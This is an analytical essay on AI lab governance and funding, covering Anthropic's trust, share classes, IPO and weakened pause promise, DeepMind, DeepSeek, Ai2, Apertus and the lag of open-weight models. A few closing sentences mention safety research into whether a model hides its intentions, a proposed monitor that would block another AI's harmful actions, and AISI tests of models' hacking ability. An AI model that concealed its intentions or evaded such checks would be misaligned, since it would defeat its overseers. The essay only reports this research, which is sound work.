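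Trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect may own its stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, held 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the listing price. A charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million of stock. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, proposed to buy $3 million.

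The trust's power over the board grew slowly. According to early descriptions, it would elect a majority of directors by 2027. An earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation set the deadline at the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. Anthropic had raised more than twice that amount by late 2024, so the trust might have gained its majority well before 2026 if the board had made that determination promptly.

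Zinner says the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

By October his doubt looked reasonable. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed six sitting directors. The trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The certificate then in force let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tied vote.

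### Five classes of share

The listing added a share class for the founders. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in thezvi. "General votes" are votes by shareholders as a whole, including elections of directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
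| F (one share) | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain special matters only |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

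Class N shares usually turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity.

The Information reported before the filing that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes and held small stakes compared with other technology founders. Anthropic's leaders together own about an eighth of the company. Amazon and Google together own 28%, but in Class N stock. Without the Class F share, the founders could have lost general votes to anyone who bought enough Class A stock.

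### Removing the chief executive

The trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can only elect and remove directors, but they can replace the chief executive. With four of seven board seats, the trust would seem to have enough votes to replace him through the board.

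However, the trust can only nominate the director for its fourth seat, and the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. That article rounds the founders' 50.1% up to 51%, so it may be inexact elsewhere. But Zinner, who cites the final prospectus, also reports that one of the trust's four seats requires an extra approval.

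The founders are expected to control the nominating committee, which limits the trust's choice of directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors to run such a committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from this rule. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and its president, on the committee.

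Suppose the trustees want Dario Amodei removed and the three directors elected by the general vote want him to stay. The trust can replace any of its first three directors who refuse to vote for removal. The vote is then tied at three to three, and the jointly approved director decides. The trustees cannot replace this director without the committee's consent, even if he or she supports Amodei. A founder can therefore stay in charge as long as one director whom the founders helped choose supports him.

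Winning the board vote might not be enough, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold equity worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. A rival would have needed about $25 billion to compensate OpenAI's staff, so nobody could easily buy out Anthropic's. But the listing lets employees sell their shares over time, and once they have sold, they lose less money by leaving. They would also see the share price react to a dismissal within minutes.

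### Electing the other three directors

The founders decide who fills the remaining three seats. Each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the pattern of the Class A votes, according to Popular AI.

Each founder also has about 1.6% of the general votes through ordinary shares. If all seven agree, they control about 61% of these votes. Selling more Class A stock cannot reduce the 50.1%. Anthropic warns buyers of this stock that they cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

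Founders of listed technology companies often keep a majority of the votes, which usually lets them choose the whole board. At Anthropic, the founders' majority decides only three seats and gives them a say in the trust's fourth seat. If the founders and the trust disagree, neither can be sure of controlling the board.

### Changing or abolishing the trust

Accounts of how shareholders could override the trust differ, partly because Anthropic's documents have changed:

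- In 2023, legal scholars wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers, according to *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.
- In June 2026, before the filing was public, Fortune (2026) described a paper that said a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.
- In October, loops found no clause in the certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust. The certificate allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock, but only if the trust consented and several classes of shareholder approved by a supermajority. The writer inferred that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.
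- After the listing, NPR reported that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

In NPR's account, which is the most recent, abolishing the trust takes more than a simple majority of founders. Four founders can elect directors, but any one founder can block the trust's abolition by refusing to agree.

The shareholder vote is an obstacle to the founders only if it excludes the Class F share, because counting that share would give seven founders voting together the majority they need. Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", which suggests they need other people's votes.

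The founders own about 22% of the Class A stock. If the majority must come from that class, they need another 28% of it, or a little over a third of the shares they don't own. Employees could plausibly supply those votes. Their estimated $232 billion in holdings is about 2.4 billion shares at the first day's closing price, or 32% of the class. Some of that is presumably options and unvested stock that cannot vote yet, and the estimate may include the founders' own shares. Any special votes employees have through Class E could help make up any shortfall.

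Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, described to NPR a hypothetical case in which the trustees want to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months for more safety tests. The founders and employees, he said, could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Even without a completed vote, trustees who know they can be abolished might not press a demand that all seven founders oppose.

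There is also a case for an override, because the trustees choose their own successors and the public cannot vote them out. If they became incompetent or wanted to harm the company, someone would need a way to remove them. The paper that Fortune discusses presents Anthropic as a better model than OpenAI because of its override, though it does not claim that Anthropic has resolved the tension between mission and profit. Investors may also be more willing to accept a powerful trust if they know it can be dissolved. But if the override depends on the founders' consent, it does little to protect investors from a trust that the founders like.

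The founders' power will end when most of them have left. The Class F share then disappears and the board divides into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Class E disappears too. Class A holders would then control the general vote but not the trust's seats, so someone who bought every Class A share could still elect only a minority of the board, and would have to wait for the terms to expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks the founders will keep control until after the most important period of AI development. It is unclear who could abolish the trust once that no longer depends on seven active founders.

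### What investors bought in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share and settled on $83, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options and unvested shares (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026)). The offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.91 on the second.

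Zinner calculates that the public offering, a $26 billion private sale and the underwriters' extra shares raised nearly $120 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and the founders' sales. Suppliers had already offered about $12.5 billion of this, subject to conditions. Google's $10 billion stock purchase halved the $20 billion it had promised to provide later, and AMD's $2.5 billion also counted toward an earlier commitment.

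Anthropic's public offering raised about $94 billion including extra shares, more than the $86.25 billion that SpaceX raised in June on the same basis. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offering fell short of SpaceX's, but it counts the extra shares only for SpaceX.

Public buyers paid $81.3 billion for about 13% of the Class A stock, a stake that carries about 6.5% of the general votes. The general votes can elect at most three directors, and the founders already hold a majority of those votes. The seven companies in the private sale (Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners) received no general votes. Most of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing, and Zinner notes that their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw their financing.

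Investors therefore bought a record amount of stock with no prospect of controlling the company. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, objected that the founders' power leaves "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism" (HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*). He accepted that a public benefit corporation could in theory balance safety and growth better. Despite his objection, other investors paid more than the planned price.

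This is strong evidence that a frontier lab can raise money without selling control, but weaker evidence that investors will trust overseers with no financial stake. Much of the power stays with the seven founders, who each own more than $20 billion of stock and gain when other shareholders do. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but each would still keep about $4 billion, and the charities would also benefit from a higher share price. An investor who worries that the trust will put safety before profit can hope that the founders will restrain it.

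Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock, worth roughly $55 billion at the listing price, to the public benefit fund. The fund may do a great deal of good with the money, but its shares have no votes, so it cannot influence how Anthropic develops AI.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

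The reasoning behind this condition is probably that Anthropic could spend part of a six-month lead on safety and still be in front, whereas pausing when level with a rival would give that rival the lead and might not make the world any safer. Mowshowitz found the same position in the registration statement. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI.

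The argument has some force, since a unilateral pause does not stop other labs. But if every leading lab reasons this way, none pauses, even if all would prefer a slower pace. The condition also requires someone to judge how far ahead Anthropic is. Its managers have the best information about this and also the most reason to conclude that the lead is too small. The earlier promise was useful partly because it did not depend on this judgment.

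Pausing training has also become expensive. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year from October 2026, or $5.9 billion a month. Its revenue, at the October rate, is about $6.8 billion a month. A pause would not stop sales immediately, but Anthropic would still be paying for computers it had rented partly to build new models, while its rivals released theirs.

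The trust's directors could instruct Anthropic's management to stop the next training run if they won over the jointly approved member, but no known rule requires them to. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The anonymous newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* concludes that none of Anthropic's own policy, its customers, its suppliers, its public shareholders and the trust is set up to delay the next run. This is too strong in the case of the trust, given its directors' power.

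The timing makes it hard to say whether the trust failed its first serious test. Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four directors to the month of the policy change, and its appointees became a majority only in April. Outsiders do not know whether the trustees objected or agreed. The trustees may have found the argument about competitors persuasive, as many people who worry about AI risk do. Still, the trust's directors had a majority for at least part of the following months and could have pressed for the old promise, but there is no public sign that they did.

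On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei made a pledge that sounded much like the old one. He said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Anews reports no exception for cases where a rival is close behind. If he meant it literally, the pledge is stricter than Anthropic's written policy. It would be more credible if the company put it back into the policy and had the trust's directors enforce it.

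The promise weakened without investors controlling the board. Anthropic changed it nine months before the listing, when Google and Amazon held non-voting shares. The pressure to change it came from trying to stay at the frontier, which is also why Anthropic needed investors' money. A nonprofit with the same goal would have faced the same competitors, though it might have owed its suppliers less.

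### How independent the trust is

The oldest criticism of the trust is that nobody has seen it use its power against shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do "anything that stockholders don't like". Since then the trust has elected several directors, so it has some power, but there is still no public case of it removing a director, or of its directors outvoting the founders on a safety question.

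The trustees' backgrounds have also disappointed some people who hoped for close technical scrutiny. According to the filing, the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The board has a safety and risk committee, but its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, come from the drug industry and government. Narasimhan has relevant experience deciding whether products are safe enough to sell, but he would still depend on Anthropic's staff to explain what a model can do.

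Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' part in selecting the first ones could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence. It could do both, because a trustee who shares the founders' views would probably resist investors who wanted to abandon the mission, but might be slow to notice if the founders themselves drifted from it.

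Unlike the board of OpenAI's Foundation, Anthropic's trustees are a separate group from the company directors they elect, so they can replace a director without voting on their own conduct. However, turnover has been a problem. Two of the first trustees had left by April 2024, and their seats stayed empty for some time. One of them, Paul Christiano, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

Outsiders also have difficulty making the trustees do their job. According to the legal scholars' 2023 account, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the stock for long enough, but not by the public, even though the trust is meant to benefit humanity. An attorney general couldn't intervene on the grounds that worked against OpenAI's first restructuring plan either, because no charity owns Anthropic.

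Defenders of the arrangement can argue that it gives directors more freedom to refuse a takeover bid. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk unsuited to running the site, but that his 2022 offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the public interest before accepting such a bid. At Anthropic, the founders' votes and the trust's seats would also make it very hard for a buyer to bypass the directors. The structure is probably better at preventing outside takeovers than at correcting the people already in charge.

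### What xAI did with the same legal form

HeadTopics notes that Musk's company xAI also began as a benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI had no charitable parent and no trust electing its directors, so no body responsible for protecting its public purpose could block the change. A benefit corporation can normally drop the status by amending its certificate of incorporation if its owners agree.

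That would be harder at Anthropic. Under Delaware law, the board must normally propose a change to the certificate before shareholders vote on it. Directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose one, and KSL reports that Anthropic's rules would bind directors to the public benefit purpose even if someone not committed to the mission acquired the trust's share. The founders could win the shareholder vote with their 50.1%, but they would first have to persuade the trust's directors or gather enough votes to abolish the trust.

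## AI labs funded by a parent company, an owner, donors or the state

A lab does not need outside shareholders if a parent company, a rich owner, donors or a government will pay instead. DeepMind, DeepSeek, the Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss project Apertus have each relied on one of these. DeepMind and DeepSeek reached the frontier or came within months of it, and in both cases whoever paid kept control. The Allen Institute and Apertus serve a public purpose and have no owner who profits, but their models are much weaker.

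### DeepMind inside Google

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind, a London AI lab, to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. They asked Google to set up an ethics board and to keep the technology out of military use. Google agreed to the board but never announced who sat on it.

After buying DeepMind, Google paid its bills. According to DeepMind's UK accounts, the lab lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. DeepMind reported a profit the next year, but its revenue came from other companies in the same group, so the profit doesn't show what outside customers would have paid.

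DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists a partial spin-out among the options they proposed. They also wanted a legal structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The Times of India's *When Sundar Pichai made it clear to Demis Hassabis*, citing a recent book by Sebastian Mallaby, mentions a "3-3-3" oversight board, presumably with nine seats in three equal groups, and a $1 billion plan for leaving Google.

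DeepMind's plan to walk away from Google was a weak threat. The lab spent $442 million in 2017, so $1 billion would have lasted a little over two years at that rate, and Google would presumably have kept the technology it had bought.

Google ended the talks on DeepMind's independence in April 2021. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. According to The Verge Today, Google objected that independence made no sense given how much money it had put into the lab. Mallaby instead attributes the decision to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who considered AI too central to the company's main business to spin out.

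The second reason is harder to negotiate around, because Google wanted to use DeepMind's technology itself and no share of the profits would have replaced that. A funder that wants only a financial return will accept a share of the profits, as OpenAI's investors did while its nonprofit went on choosing the directors. A parent company that needs a lab's work may therefore fund it more generously than an ordinary investor would, but be less willing to give up control.

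DeepMind has since lost more of its independence. Google merged it with its other main AI group in 2023. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped being its chief executive, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Pichai but does not have that title (Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026)). Three engineers, who asked for anonymity, said the lab was being partly absorbed into the rest of the company (Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026)). Google said Hassabis was moving to an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. The lab had missed deadlines, so Google may have wanted faster products rather than tighter control, but in either case DeepMind had no body of its own that could object.

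The condition on military use also seems to have failed. The forum post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* discusses the resignation of Alex Turner, who had tried to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The post argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that this would never happen. The sale agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke a contract or abandoned an informal promise. Either way, the founders gave up their means of enforcing the condition when they sold their shares.

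The arrangement has worked well for building models. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, slightly above the best models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released by then. At the end of May it was less than three points behind the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

### DeepSeek and its founder's hedge fund

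Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, until 2026, according to Techzine's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek is set to raise 6 billion euros*. High-Flyer trades by computer, so it already owned thousands of AI chips and employed people who knew how to use them.

DeepSeek became famous partly for how little it seemed to spend. Its technical report on the V3 model, from December 2024, gives this calculation:

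2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The chip-hours cover V3's main training run and the shorter stages that followed it. The $2 is an assumed rental price, although DeepSeek used its own chips. DeepSeek acknowledges in the report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes salaries, data and the cost of owning chips while they are idle. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1, its reasoning model, at $294,000, which again covers only computing for the final training.

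In early 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis tried to estimate the rest. It thought DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and that the servers would cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to run over four years. The total, about $2.5 billion, is more than 450 times the published figure, but the two numbers measure different things. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, and High-Flyer may have used some of the chips for trading.

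If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, the computers cost Liang about $640 million a year. Anthropic spent around $3.4 billion in 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that when R1 came out in January 2025, it matched the score the best closed model had reached 130 days earlier. So a single owner could pay for a lab close to the frontier at that time, for much less than Anthropic was spending.

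But in June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round (The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*). Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan of it. A second round in October raised about 100 billion yuan (The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*). If Liang put nothing into the second round, outsiders have provided about 130 billion yuan, or $19 billion. That is more than the largest gap between Anthropic's spending and its revenue, which was about $13 billion.

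In DeepSeek's first round, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages rather than into the company itself. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report that Reuters could not verify. The exception was a Chinese state fund for AI, which invested directly, can sell at any time and was the only outside investor to get votes. Outlook Business's *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* puts the fund's investment at about $150 million, or 2% of the round.

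It is unclear whether investors in the second round accepted the same terms. They valued DeepSeek at about 500 billion yuan before their investment, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. At the reported valuations, the two rounds together account for a little over a quarter of the company, including the stake Liang bought. DeepSeek plans to reorganize and then list its shares in China, probably in early 2027, which could change who has voting rights.

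Liang's reasons for taking the money seem to include the cost of computing. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* reports that DeepSeek is building a data center in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips, over three times the number of Nvidia chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate. Techzine notes that DeepSeek's V4 model, from April 2026, was less competitive than R1 had been. However, in April DeepSeek was reportedly discussing a raise of as little as $300 million, which would hardly pay for such a data center. A market price for the shares may also have helped DeepSeek keep staff who could earn equity elsewhere.

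DeepSeek is good evidence that investors will fund a lab they can't control, but it does little to show that anyone can hold the lab to a purpose. Liang has told investors that he puts research on AGI ahead of short-term profit and will keep publishing his models, but no trust, charity or board can make him do either. If he changes his mind, the only outsider known to have a vote is a state fund with its own priorities.

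### Two nonprofits that live on gifts and grants

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) as a nonprofit in Seattle in 2014. His company and later his estate funded it. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. If the foundation paid out the usual 5% a year, it would have $155 million annually for everything it supports, which is what Anthropic spent on compute about every three days in the first half of 2026.

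Ai2 also receives public money. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years, about half of it from Nvidia, for an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. The total is slightly more than OpenAI's early donors gave in cash.

Ai2 spends its money on models that other researchers can examine completely. Many companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the weights reveal little about how the developer made the model. A report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ai2 also publishes its training data and code, so researchers can check whether a model learned some habit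 from a particular set of documents, which is impossible with weights alone.

Ai2's models are small by frontier standards. Ai2 put the cost of training Olmo 3, its main language model of November 2025, at about $2.75 million. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. It came close to the performance of a Chinese model of the same size from seven months earlier, which was far from the frontier. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 began a week of releases covering model training, research agents and robotics. One of them, described in Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, is a research agent with 4 billion parameters that learned to search in simulated environments. An open-weight model that Amazon released on the same day has 1.1 trillion parameters.

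Ai2's position weakened in 2026. Its main funder prefers applied AI to costly frontier research, and is replacing yearly funding with grants for specific proposals. Ali Farhadi, the institute's chief executive, left for Microsoft in March, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the Olmo models and the $152 million project. Ai2 has found other donors, but for narrower work. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google gave the institute about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits for a climate model.

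Ai2 changed direction because a donor with no financial stake, rather than an investor, wanted different research. The people who had done the earlier research left for a company that could pay for it. The nondistribution constraint does not stop donors from changing their priorities.

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, tries to pursue a safety mission at low cost by not competing to build the most capable model. It started with about $30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn. Bengio wants to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. For example, it could estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will do harm, so that a company could block the action if the probability is too high.

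### Apertus, a Swiss public model

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed the language model Apertus and released it in September 2025. The state had already bought the computer for the project, a public supercomputer called Alps with 11,000 Nvidia chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, traces the project to the launch of Alps. The researchers wanted to know whether Alps could handle frontier-scale training, and they wanted Switzerland to have some control over a technology it expected to depend on.

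The Swiss team paid for computing time with a grant from the supercomputing center rather than investors' money. *Apertus* (Hernandez-Cano et al., 2025) reports training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, using about 6 million chip-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, this would cost $12 million. The true cost to the public is higher, because the estimate leaves out salaries and experiments, and the state has to pay for the supercomputer even when it is idle.

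A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is nearly twice Epoch's figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3 and slightly more than its figure of 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored. Apertus, by contrast, performed about as well on general language tests as a model of the same size that Meta released in July 2024.

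So the Swiss had enough compute for the final run of a much better model. Apertus is weaker partly because they chose to leave out data from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, and to cover more than 1,000 languages. The Chinese labs also used a more efficient design, in which only a small part of the model processes each word, and they trained more heavily for reasoning after the main run. Finding designs and methods that work takes many experiments, and this kind of research cost OpenAI far more in 2024 than its final runs did. A government that budgets only for the final run should therefore expect a model about as good as Apertus.

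The state-funded project also relied on private suppliers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls the help of engineers from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE instrumental. But neither company got shares or votes. *Buy versus Build an LLM* says the project aimed to let poorer institutions reuse any part of the work, a goal that investors would hardly have funded.

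### What a larger public laboratory would cost

Several groups have proposed a much larger public AI laboratory, often comparing it to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Their cost estimates differ mainly because the proposals would pay for different things.

- Computing for academics. In 2023 a US government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computers and data, at $2.6 billion over six years.
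- Large data centers. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Companies and public bodies would share them, and no single lab would own them.
- A frontier lab. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) that a European lab able to compete would need €30–35 billion in its first three years.

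The last estimate was reasonable when the think tank made it. From its founding to June 2026, Anthropic spent about $31 billion, counting both its revenue and the investors' money it had used up, which is a little less than the proposed European budget of roughly $35–40 billion. But Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026 alone were about $17 billion, while the European lab would have had $12–14 billion for a whole year. A parliament that approved the budget in 2025 would have found it too small for the frontier by 2026 and would have had to vote for more.

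A public lab would also have to replace the revenue from customers, which has covered most of Anthropic's spending. A government could charge for its models too, but if the lab gave them away or stopped work to study a risk, taxpayers would have to cover nearly everything. Governments can afford that, since a few technology companies now spend far more than such a lab would need each year on data centers. But the government would have to defend a large sum in every budget, and ministers could cut it or attach conditions, much as Ai2's funder did.

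### How far behind open-weight models are

A lab with little money could let other labs pay to discover what works, then follow a few months later. Open-weight models are the best test of this strategy because researchers have repeatedly measured how far they lag behind the frontier. The table gives the main results from 2026.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
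| Epoch AI | May | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware (on Mozilla) | September | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General capability | 3 months |

For each day from January to May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient toward open models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the old leader in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

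The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. One of the simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as a closed model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

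Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag on cyber tasks in October, when Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the longer lag doesn't establish that the gap had widened again.

These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. The post's estimate may be too high, since testers often run open models through other companies' servers, which can make them perform worse. Epoch and Raschka both point out that closed labs also keep some of their best models private, and outsiders can't measure the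 gap to those.

The open models in these comparisons also come from companies backed by investors or large businesses. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models in December, was raising money at a valuation of $50 billion, and Amazon made the leading American open model. Ai2's and Switzerland's models lag much further behind. So a lab can keep its lag to a few months with billions of dollars, or with thousands of chips and an unusually efficient team, but not by living on grants.

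Followers do save a lot of money, however. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Some of the saving comes from better methods and some from the leaders' own work. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. A follower that relies on distillation can't lower the cost of AI progress on its own, because another developer has to build the stronger model first.

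### Does a safety mission need frontier models?

One argument that safety labs need to work with frontier models is that dangerous abilities can appear there first. AISI found that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. It warned that its results for open models do not predict whether those models will make the same jumps. A safety lab that worked only with open models that summer would have been studying systems that had not made this jump, while companies were already deploying ones that had.

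AISI can measure the most capable models without training any, because their developers give it access. A government institute costs far less than a frontier lab, and it has no product of its own whose release it might want to excuse. But it can see only what the developers let it see. The company keeps a closed model's weights, so outsiders can send the model questions but usually can't study what happens inside it.

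For that kind of research, a model from a few months ago is often good enough. AISI says that some safety work requires access to a model's weights, and its own team for this work uses open models. Researchers can start with a downloaded model to study whether it hides its intentions, or how training on one set of documents changes its behavior. A method that fails on this model would probably fail on a stronger one too, but a method that succeeds still needs to be tested on a frontier model.

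Such research is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost, at list prices, about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A university with $10,000 could run the attack more than 8,000 times with DeepSeek's model. The largest models are harder to host privately, though. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and Mozilla's setup for it lists 64 or more chips. A small lab would usually have to rent the chips or accept a weaker model.

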